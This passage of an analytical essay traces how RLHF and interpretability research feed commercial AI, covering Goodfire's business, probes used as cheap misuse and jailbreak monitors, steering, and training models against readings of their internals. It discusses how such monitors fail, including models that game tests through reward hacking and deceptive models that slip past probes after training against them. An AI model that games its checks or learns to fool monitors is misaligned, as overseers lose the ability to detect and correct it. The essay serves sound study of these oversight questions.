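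Ngo includes himself, writing that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

In the comments, Ngo sketches how the meaning of "good for alignment" stretched. Christiano began with theoretical work aimed directly at alignment. At OpenAI, he justified RLHF as a way to get more of that work going. Amodei then justified scaling up language models partly because human feedback needed a model worth giving feedback to. Each step is plausible, but its credibility depends on the one before, and by the end "good for alignment" covers building the most powerful language model in the world. Ngo sees the same pattern in Anthropic's first paper, which proposed to "tackle alignment directly"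 by training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. No such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic had to create the one it planned to align.

WebGPT is his best example. The model answered questions by searching the web and quoting what it found, and contractors compared its answers. The honesty argument was enough to persuade Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders, who all cared about alignment, to join. A researcher from the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", since WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training.

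The commercial potential of a system that answers ordinary people's questions is much easier to see than that of a backflipping robot, so if anyone should have foreseen the effect, it was the people working on WebGPT in 2021. One colleague remembers arguing with them, but his recollection is weaker evidence that the effect was foreseeable than it seems. He argued that honesty was a poor reason for the project, which is different from predicting that it would start a race.

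Ngo's evidence from DeepMind is less convincing. He recalls people there arguing that language models were a safer path to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers with the same views then added reinforcement learning to language models, and he takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But RLHF starts with a model trained to imitate text and applies a penalty for moving far from that model. Someone could sincerely fear agents that learn everything from reward in a virtual world and still think a small amount of reinforcement learning is acceptable.

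Several commenters disputed how much motives explain. One thought people just disagreed about hard questions, such as whether AI systems will do most of the alignment research. If they will, speeding up capabilities does much less harm. Another pointed out that Christiano and Hilton both left OpenAI for a small theory organization, which is surprising if they mainly wanted to be near power. Ngo answered that the benefits of working at a leading company diminish after a few years. A third told Ngo that to show rationalization he would have to show either that an honest accounting would find net harm or that the arguments were too bad or inconsistent to be sincere. Ngo agreed, and said he didn't feel able to show the first.

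The reply that moved Ngo most was about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic about AI as anyone in the field. One commenter said Yudkowsky had liked the early RLHF work, and another clarified that this meant the 2020 summarization paper, which pleased him because it recognised that the method would break down if pushed too hard and measured when. Ngo called this surprising and useful, and said it might move him somewhat from thinking the work went badly in a predictable way towards thinking it was a reasonable bet at the time. Yudkowsky's approval suggests the danger wasn't obvious, though he was judging the paper's science and may not have been thinking about its commercial use.

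Sam Marks, whose job grew out of this work, wrote that he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He thinks it is bad science to skip simple methods. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debate itself was helping or only the human feedback that came with it. He agrees that he should stop following this policy if it did harm overall, but he isn't yet persuaded that it did.

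Irving had written earlier, when explaining why he joined the British government's AI Security Institute, that safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day", which suggests he was aware of the downside.

### Would any rule have caught it in 2018?

Christiano conceded part of Ngo's point about bias in a reply to a commenter, who had compared building small examples of dangerous AI behaviour to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Christiano replied that most of these experiments are harmless, because a weak model that overpowers a weak overseer can't do anything outside the lab. But he agreed that people are likely to underestimate the risks of their own work, both because they are attached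 to it and because the people least worried about a project are the most likely to do it. The second reason applies even if nobody is biased, since if ten researchers estimate a project's harm, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead.

He therefore thinks outside accountability and oversight are reasonable. He was talking about accidents and misuse, but his reasoning applies equally to commercial side effects. But an outside reviewer in 2018 would have seen an agent playing Atari games and doing a backflip, and would probably have approved the research. By 2021 Habryka was in effect acting as an outside reviewer and raised the right concern, but nobody was obliged to answer him.

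Christiano's other rule is that research should come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. This rule covers the benefits of research but not its downsides. RLHF easily meets it, because it is an important failure when models don't do what people want.

Two proposals from 2023 deal directly with interpretability. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports interpretability research but argues in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should keep closed any findings that could significantly advance capabilities. He suggests sharing these within a network of people committed to not using them that way. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan prefer to decide case by case in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, weighing how much a result helps alignment against how much it helps capability.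 They would first show risky results to a few trusted people and organizations, and publish the rest widely.

Both rules require someone to guess which results are risky, and RLHF didn't look risky in 2018. They also wouldn't have stopped ChatGPT, because OpenAI had done the research itself, though secrecy might have slowed down Meta and other companies that followed. Similarly, the rules wouldn't stop a company from selling the results of its own interpretability research.

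The commenter who regards commercially useful safety work as worse than useless by default has a much blunter rule. It would have flagged RLHF at once, given the hopes for wider uses in the 2017 paper, but it would also flag nearly everything that makes AI systems behave better. Another commenter found a gap in the reasoning behind the rule. A problem can be obvious enough for a company to fix but not obvious enough to make the world stop and wait for the fix, so there may be no pause in which to catch up on the work that safety researchers put off.

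Measurement might replace some of the guesswork. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether models' scores on safety tests rise with their general capability. Scores on about half the tests correlated strongly with capability, including tests of how well a model matches human preferences, as one of the researchers noted under Ngo's essay. Ren, Basart and colleagues want safety researchers to report this correlation instead of arguing about relevance. The correlation would be a useful warning today, but calculating it requires many models to compare, and in 2018 there weren't any.

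Ngo proposes norms for people rather than tests for projects. He says that anyone who claims to speed AI up only where it helps is like an investor who plans to ride a bubble and sell just before it bursts. He wants researchers to choose as if they were choosing for many others like them. One commenter noticed that this can also be a reason to build AI, because if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, only people who don't worry will be left building it.

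Ngo also wants people to be willing to give up money, prestige and power. But outsiders rarely see restraint. A member of a Prague research group wrote that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, published none of them, and got almost no credit for it. Ngo himself criticized Amodei for not holding back an influential paper on how models improve with scale, then withdrew the claim after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months.

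His most practical proposal is that people state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say so when those beliefs turn out false. Doing this wouldn't have raised concerns about RLHF in 2018 either, but it could have led people to reconsider the work before ChatGPT. Christiano expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on a small version of GPT-3, and much of the case for doing RLHF early depended on reaching those methods soon. If he had published that expectation in 2019, its failure would have been public while OpenAI was still turning RLHF into a product.

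## What interpretability sells, and to whom

In 2018, no product contained RLHF, so nobody could observe customers using it. Interpretability is easier to judge in advance because Google and Anthropic already use some of its tools in their products, and Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, has raised at least $200 million to sell such tools. Goodfire's clients and partners include an online retailer, a hospital and a maker of biology models, all with very different needs.

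### Cheap monitoring

AI companies try to catch users who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The obvious method is to have a second language model read every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, points out that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first.

Long conversations make the problem worse. A monitor that judges each message alone will miss a request that someone has spread over several harmless-looking messages, so it is safer to reread the whole conversation every time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes a formula for what this costs. For N messages of ℓ tokens each, at a price of κ per token, the reading comes to

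κ · ℓ · N(N + 1) / 2

A conversation of 20 messages with 200 tokens each contains 4,000 tokens, but the monitor reads 42,000. (It could avoid some of the expense by storing its earlier work, which the formula ignores.)

A probe uses far less compute because the main model has already computed the activations that the probe reads. If a layer produces 8,000 activations, a linear probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token. A model with 100 billion parameters needs around 100 billion.

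*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, compared probes with separate classifiers for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe did about as well as a classifier 2% of the main model's size, with almost no extra computation. A copy of the main model's final layer, retrained as a detector, beat classifiers a quarter of the main model's size. In a 50-layer model, running one extra layer adds about 2% to the computation.

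These results are a better guide to the commercial value of probes than the doubling of costs. If a linear probe replaces a classifier 2% of the model's size, it saves the company roughly 2% of its computing bill, or $200 million a year on a hypothetical annual bill of $10 billion. The retrained layer could save over $2 billion, but only if the company would otherwise have paid for a classifier a quarter of the model's size.

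In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth reported for TIME in November 2026 that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails, which flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Google has also put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines probes with a larger classifier. By Anthropic's own measurements, the system refused only 0.05% of real traffic and used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run its large classifier on every exchange. Part of that saving came from using the large classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

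Probes take little compute, so it is also practical to watch for many things at once. *GateWatch* (2026) stress-tested a design with 1,000 probes running alongside a model.

Probes have weaknesses that a test score can hide. The DeepMind team found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, which are common in real use. Researchers often report a probe's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bad example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites work showing that a probe with an AUC of 0.998 may have learned to detect something that accompanied malicious content in the test data rather than the malicious content itself.

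A further difficulty is that misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations involve misuse, and that a probe and a language-model monitor each catch 90% of misuse and wrongly flag 1% of everything else. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results are as follows.

| Monitor | Conversations the language model reads | Misuse caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 9,999 |
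| Language model alone | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 |
| Language model checks what the probe flags | 10,089 | 81 | 100 |

The combination misses nine more cases, but it costs about a hundredth as much as the language model alone and raises far fewer false alarms. In practice the probe and the language model would make some of the same mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends this combination. It found that probes did about as well as medium-sized language models at spotting conversations where an error could seriously harm the user. It left open whether a probe can detect anything dangerous that a monitor reading the text could not.

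For now, probes mostly save model developers money. A company without them could run a small classifier instead, pay somewhat more and sell the same chatbot. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that researchers haven't yet shown that using model internals achieves anything important apart from catching misuse. He does not know of a lie detector he would trust, and he considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in its pre-release reports experimental.

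### Rakuten and the case for sparse autoencoders

A company needs access to a model's activations to use a probe on it. Customers who rent a closed model over the internet lack that access, so buyers outside the big AI companies are mostly firms that run open models themselves.

One documented example is Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that wanted to detect personal information, such as names and addresses, in English and Japanese messages to its AI agents. Goodfire built probes that read the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations. According to the report that the two companies wrote together, the probes performed about as well as a language model judging each message and were far cheaper. They also generalized from synthetic training messages to real ones much better than other kinds of probe. That would be valuable to any company with good reason not to train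 on its customers' private messages.

Independent tests make this second result look like an exception. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions in which they expected sparse autoencoders to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. They then compared several methods and kept the one that did best on a validation set. Adding sparse autoencoder probes to the candidates brought no consistent improvement over ordinary methods alone, though the probes beat those methods on some datasets.

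Nanda's team at DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Simple linear probes detected it almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompts they had not been trained on, and sparse autoencoder probes did worse. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a wider disappointment in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the features of the same model got different maps, and using the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

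Rakuten's messages may be one of the datasets where the features help. But Goodfire was testing its own product, and one favourable case can't outweigh a negative result across 113 datasets. The cost advantage over a language model is much more believable, partly because simple probes are also cheaper than a language model.

### Steering against a well-written prompt

Goodfire's first product, Ember, launched in December 2024 and was built around steering. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, describes it as a hosted service that lets developers control a model's features directly. Anthropic had given the best-known demonstration of steering earlier that year. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

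A customer who wants a chatbot to talk about a bridge can ask it to. Steering therefore has to compete with prompting, which is nearly free, and with fine-tuning, which many companies already know how to do.

Wu, Arora and colleagues compared these options in *AxBench* (2025), using two of Google's small open models. The models had to respond to ordinary instructions while expressing some given concept. A language model then graded each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept (c), whether it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score was

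3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any of the three grades was zero. A response that talks fluently about the bridge but ignores the question thus scores nothing. Prompting averaged about 0.9 and the best fine-tuning method about 0.7. Steering with sparse autoencoder features averaged less than 0.2.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) later narrowed the gap. It argues that earlier tests often picked the wrong features, ones that respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on what the model writes. Keeping only features with a clear effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with some methods that train on labelled examples. However, tripling a score of less than 0.2 would still leave it well behind prompting.

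Steering could still sell where a prompt isn't enough. A user can talk a chatbot out of following its instructions, but can't directly undo a change that the developer makes to its activations. The developer can also adjust the strength of steering smoothly, and steering adds no text for the model to read. Goodfire has shown that steering is feasible on a model with a trillion parameters by steering Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, in the middle of its reasoning. The preparation included recording three billion activations in one night. The engineering was impressive, but Goodfire presented it as infrastructure for its research and named no customer for it.

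### Debugging for firms that adapt models

A company that adapts an open model to its own needs often finds that the training had unintended effects. It then usually guesses which training data caused the problem, changes the data and trains again. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, compares this with writing software without error messages. He thinks good debugging tools might have helped OpenAI diagnose what made its testers uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o before it launched.

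The clearest case so far involves Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes its models with their training data and methods. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had studied its preference training. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader improvements. In effect, this is a tool for repairing the kind of training that RLHF made standard.

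The case is promising because Ai2's openness lets other researchers check the work. It is also unusually easy, since Goodfire could inspect all the training data. A firm that adapts someone else's open model often has only the weights and its own additional data. Ai2 is also a research institute, so its example does not show how much a business would pay.

Anthropic has also tested whether interpretability helps find faults in models. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively, though he doesn't claim that they would have failed without the tools.

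By September 2026, Goodfire was marketing a product called Silico, with separate versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, advertises a research agent at $1,000 a month. Goodfire's research that month also included probes for reward hacking. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports finding a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating and proposes using it to catch cheating while a model runs. This would interest anyone who trains agents, because an agent that games its tests is both less safe and a worse product.

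### Lenders and hospitals

In some industries, buyers avoid AI because they can't explain its decisions. Amodei's example is mortgage lending, where United States law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A language model can produce a reason when asked, but that reason may have little to do with how the model reached its decision.

Interpretability could in principle supply the real reasons for a model's lending decisions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply it commercially, especially where customers place a high value on explanations, and he urged competitors who disliked this to invest in the field too. He named no lender that planned to use it. Banks have long used simpler statistical models that their staff can inspect, so an interpretable language model would be worth adopting only if it made better lending decisions than those models.

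It would also have to explain decisions almost completely. Suppose a lender finds that a feature for low income contributed to a rejection. Another feature, closely related to the applicant's ethnicity, could also have contributed, so this finding alone would not show that the decision was lawful.

Researchers disagree about how near such an account is. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in an essay that neural networks look opaque largely because researchers have used bad tools. In 2023 he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old and fairly small model. With help from modern AI, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda replied that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee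 a complete picture. Neurons can also act in combination. Nanda was concerned with hidden plans, but the same difficulty applies to mortgages.

Hospitals are cautious for similar reasons. Goodfire is collaborating with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Balsam said at the announcement that many clinical uses of biological AI models remain blocked because the models are disconnected from real-world understanding. The partners hope to find new signs of disease and to help doctors check whether a model's predictions are sound. They reported no measured improvement in care when they announced the collaboration.

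### Findings from biology models

Some biology models predict things that scientists can't, and nobody knows exactly how. Someone buying interpretability for these models may care more about what the model has learned than about the model itself. For example, interpreting a medical model might reveal a pattern in patients' blood that no researcher had noticed.

Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, co-wrote an early demonstration of the approach, in which researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to human experts. Goodfire has since worked on Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a biology research organization. Ho writes that Goodfire's researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations. Biologists already knew the tree, so this is evidence that the method works rather than a discovery.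 Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, went further in a statement for SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), saying that Goodfire's tools had helped extract new biological concepts and were speeding up Arc's research.

The most valuable claim comes from Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which reports that the company found a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs) of Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by another company, Prima Mente. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. If the finding holds up in new groups of patients, a diagnostics company could pay well for it. But Goodfire is describing its own result, and many promising biomarkers fail when other researchers test them.

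These customers matter for the comparison with RLHF because they are not buying a better chatbot. Money that Mayo or Prima Mente spends on interpretability does little directly to speed up language model development, even if some of the tools carry over.

### Where Goodfire's profits would come from

Goodfire raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic in April 2025, less than a year after its founding. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In its announcement, Goodfire named the Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners and described a "model design environment" for understanding, improving and monitoring models. It also said it had halved a language model's false statements by using interpretability in training. By August, OpenAI was earning more than $40 billion a year from chatbots and other products that grew out of RLHF,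 and Goodfire's February valuation was about 3% of that amount.

The announcement doesn't give a revenue figure, and people who worry about AI risk soon asked where the profits would come from. If they come from the companies building the most powerful models, Goodfire's success would speed up those companies, or at least help them sell.

McGrath called the frontier companies terrible customers. There are very few of them and each would want exclusive rights, so Goodfire would depend on one enormous deal. A company facing such a bill would have strong reason to do the work itself, especially since its engineers already do similar work. Goodfire would also struggle to install its methods in another company's training system without revealing how they work.

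Nanda made a similar argument under his own post, from the buyer's side. He counts about five possible customers and thinks none would pay much more than the cost of rediscovering the methods. He doubts that cost would exceed $25 million and thinks it would probably be far less. The hard parts are making a method work on the customer's systems and finding the right recipe for its model, and Goodfire can do neither from outside. If he wanted to make money from this work, he would sell to firms that fine-tune open models. These firms have less money, but there are many more of them and they have less expertise.

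Even Nanda's upper limit would not justify Goodfire's valuation. Five companies paying $25 million each would bring in a one-time total of $125 million. Goodfire would need more than 10,000 subscribers to earn that much each year from research agents at $1,000 a month.

A critic of Goodfire accepted some of this but expected a frontier company to start as a partner or customer and then buy Goodfire. That would remove most of the problems McGrath had listed, because the buyer would not have to worry about exclusivity or about paying for the same methods again. He added that machine learning start-ups have done well by planning to be acquired. He also doubted that the methods would require major changes to a company's training system. He couldn't see where else the investors expected to find enough money, which somewhat puzzled Nanda too. Nanda suggested that reliable scientific discoveries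 might be lucrative, or that investors were making a very speculative bet on an exciting field, perhaps because Golden Gate Claude had impressed them.

Events later in 2026 favoured the critic. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while the company was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The price discussed was at least 200 times Nanda's limit, though Nanda was estimating what a company would pay for a method, not a whole research team, and he had mentioned an acquisition as a possibility. The two companies did not agree on an acquisition. Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超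 50 亿美元收购*, in which the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed The Information's report. Their reasoning is hard to reconcile with the view that AI developers make terrible customers.

McGrath had declined to rule out frontier companies as customers, because Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which he considered almost certainly harmless. He also allowed for methods that helped alignment and made models only slightly more capable.

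In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside organizations to assess its models from within the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what they find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the details of Goodfire's role the vaguest of the four. But the stated tasks include monitoring models, debugging unwanted behaviour and improving alignment, so Goodfire will help fix the models it assesses.

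## Interpretability signals used in training

Goodfire's work for OpenAI is mostly diagnosis. A developer could also use readings of a model's internals directly in training, by giving the model more reward when its internals look right. This is the use of interpretability most like RLHF, because it shapes what the model learns to do.

### A reward model is nearly a probe

The last step in a language model turns its final activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace that step with one that returns a single number:

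r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here h is the list of activations at the last layer after the network has read prompt x and answer y, and w is a list of weights. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for studying reward models, treats w as the natural axis along which to analyse them. A linear probe computes the same expression, usually from a middle layer. If we put this r into the formula for human preferences, the constant b cancels and the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

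1 / (1 + exp(−w · (h_A − h_B)))

This is an ordinary probe, except that it reads the difference between two answers' activations.

Training a reward model normally adjusts the whole network, so its activations change to suit the task. Fitting a probe changes only w and b, so the probe can pick up only what the network already represents. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an advantage. A large network can fit a limited set of human judgments in many ways, some of which give badly wrong scores to new answers, while a probe can fit them in far fewer ways.

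A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* found the similarity between RLHF and training on model internals reassuring, since companies have trained against reward models for years and nothing very bad seems to have happened to interpretability. But a reward model is a separate network, and its activations are not the ones an auditor would want to inspect. RLHF's history is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model is trained against readings of its own activations.

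Adding a probe to RLHF takes one extra term. If s(x, y) is the probe's score for something unwanted and λ sets how much it counts, the quantity to maximize becomes

r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y) − β · ln[ π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ]

Suppose a user asks who founded an obscure museum, and a probe estimates the chance that an answer contains an invented fact. The numbers are made up, and λ is 1.

| Answer | Reward r | Probe score s | r − λs |
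|---|---|---|---|
| A: names a founder, confidently and wrongly | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B: admits that it doesn't know | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C: names a wrong founder, but the probe misses it | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The reward model scores A above B, as hurried raters might. With β at 0.5, RLHF alone would multiply the odds of A against B by exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7. Adding the probe changes the factor to exp(−0.3/0.5), or 0.55, so training favours B, the honest answer. This happens whenever λ exceeds 0.625. People object to using interpretability signals in training because of answers like C. C scores higher than both A and B, so training will reinforce such answers if the model can learn to produce them.

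### Three ways to train on internals

Nanda's post distinguishes several methods that the debate tends to conflate. The most direct is to include the probe's score in the loss and differentiate through the probe. Training then computes how each weight in the model affects the score and adjusts the weights to lower it. This lowers the score efficiently, but the model's behaviour may not change.

A developer can instead add the score to the reward in reinforcement learning, as in the museum example, without passing gradients through the probe. The model learns only that one answer scored better than another, so it can find weaknesses in the probe only by trial and error. Nanda finds this method less concerning, though he thinks it could still break the probe. A commenter suspected it might be worse, because evasion learned from reward might also work on other probes.

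The third method changes the model's activations during training rather than the reward, for example by steering them or deleting an unwanted direction. Developers can also retrain the probe regularly with any of the three methods.

### Intentional design and the hallucination experiment

Goodfire wants to make this kind of training a separate discipline called intentional design. McGrath set out the programme in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, around the time of the company's February 2026 funding round. He describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust something and train again. He wants developers instead to see what each example would teach the model and choose which parts it should learn.

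His illustration is a text that does simple arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the training update into features of a sparse autoencoder. A feature's share of the update is roughly

average over tokens of f · (v · g)

where f is how strongly the feature is active, v is its direction and g is the gradient, the change in activations that training is pushing for. Some of the features with large shares concern arithmetic, others pirates, and some are accidents of the text, such as sentences that open with "So". Simply removing the pirate part of every update fails, because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. McGrath writes that other algorithms do work, at least for simple behaviours, and he groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation,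 the procedure that computes the gradients).

The programme's first large demonstration used the second of Nanda's methods. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to invent fewer facts. They used about 20,000 long-answer questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with access to web search, labelled the false claims in Gemma's answers. The team then trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations.

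Whenever these probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate exchange. Two other probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was these scores multiplied by ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic. Training ran for 360 steps.

The result that Goodfire advertised was 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of this did not come from changing the model.

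| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model invents less in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims | 13 |

The system reached 58% only by also generating 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to pick the best. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of about 31%, so more than half of the effect required no reinforcement learning, only probes running alongside the model. Training did help, but the trained model on its own improved by only a tenth.

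The side effects were small. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. It lost two points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and stayed within about a point of the original on nine other tests. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original's 50.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the final results, so any systematic error in its original labels would carry over to the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to limit this problem. They also found that answers occasionally became incoherent after repeated corrections.

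This improved both safety and the product. Apart from the "I don't know" answers, companies would probably pay for it as a product improvement, because invented facts are among the most visible faults of chatbots. The method was also cheap. According to Prasad and colleagues, computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 if Gemini with web search had judged every response.

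The probes read a frozen copy of Gemma rather than the model in training. The model in training supplied only text, so it couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations, only by writing text that produced high-scoring activations in the frozen copy. Any model trained against a separate reward model is in the same position, so the experiment looks more like RLHF with a reward model that takes little compute than like training a model on its own internals. Nanda hopes to use internals to reward a model for doing things for the right reasons, but this setup gives that up because a frozen copy can't reveal the reasons of a model that has since changed.

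### Deleting a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning is the best-known example of the third method, and Goodfire names it as an inspiration. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, including Nanda and Sam Marks, introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) to try to prevent emergent misalignment. This happens when a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing code with security holes, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

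The researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that stand for the unwanted concept. If v is such a direction, scaled to length one, they replace each activation h during training with

h − (h · v) v

which removes whatever part of h lies along v. The model then has to learn its task without using the concept. After training they stop the deletion and test the model as usual. On the insecure code, this cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it had trained on. That is a safety gain, and it would also appeal to any firm that has fine-tuned a model and found it behaving strangely elsewhere.

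Nanda's explanation is that training leads a model to whichever solution is easiest to learn. A model can learn to write insecure code as a narrow habit or as part of a generally malicious character, and both fit the training data. To prevent the second, a block only has to make it harder to learn than the first. But if the task can't be done without the blocked concept, training will keep pushing the model to get around the block, so the block has to be very robust.

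In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested steering a model *towards* an unwanted trait during training. If the steering already supplies the trait, the model doesn't need to learn it, so the trait should fade once the steering stops. They planted traits such as overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins in 5% of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering greatly reduced most of the traits, as did subtracting a probe-like score from the reward.

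Bhalla and colleagues also tried their methods on Dolci, an open collection of preference data. Training on it had made the model overuse bold type, tables and emoji. Subtracting a score from the reward was among the most reliable fixes, and it generally didn't reduce accuracy. Reducing emoji use only improves the product, but they found that the same data had also made the model more willing to comply with unsafe requests. The same tools can find and correct both faults, so a company that adopts them to fix formatting can also use them for safety.

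### The held-out test

Training on a model's internals already had a bad reputation when Goodfire announced its programme. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had called it "the most forbidden technique" in 2025, and many people who worry about AI risk agreed. Their main objection is that interpretability is valuable as a held-out test, a check that is not used in training.

One of Nanda's critics argued that if developers train away bad behaviour, they can still look for its causes in the model's written reasoning, and then in the internals that produce it. If they train on the internals too and the warning signs disappear, the model may have improved or its internals may have become misleading, and there is no earlier stage where developers could check which happened.

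Training against a probe can make a company more likely to release a deceptive model, even if it makes deceptive models rarer. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of the models a company trains are deceptive, and a probe flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. If the company discards every flagged model, about 1.2% of the rest are deceptive. Now suppose the company first trains against the probe, which halves the share of deceptive models to 5% but leaves the probe no more likely to flag them than honest ones. Then 5% of the models that pass are deceptive, about four times the share without that training.

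McGrath proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. In the example, if a second probe of the same quality still works after training, only about 0.6% of the models that pass it are deceptive, half the initial share. Holding back both probes would lower that share further if their mistakes were unrelated. McGrath thinks the division comes naturally, because training needs tools that use little compute, while a test before release can be slow and use much more. He would reserve the most powerful tools, such as AI agents that investigate another model's internals, for testing. He concedes that tools that share assumptions about how networks represent things could all fail together.

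He also accepted the objection for the most powerful models, writing in the discussion that followed that he would endorse such a technique in a risky situation like a frontier training run only after finding a strong solution to the problem of separating training from testing. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the host likewise reports that Balsam and McGrath call the techniques immature and think companies probably shouldn't use them on frontier models today. One of Goodfire's sharpest critics welcomed McGrath's statement and agreed that somebody should measure the size of the damage, but doubted that a company with a business to build was the best one to do it.

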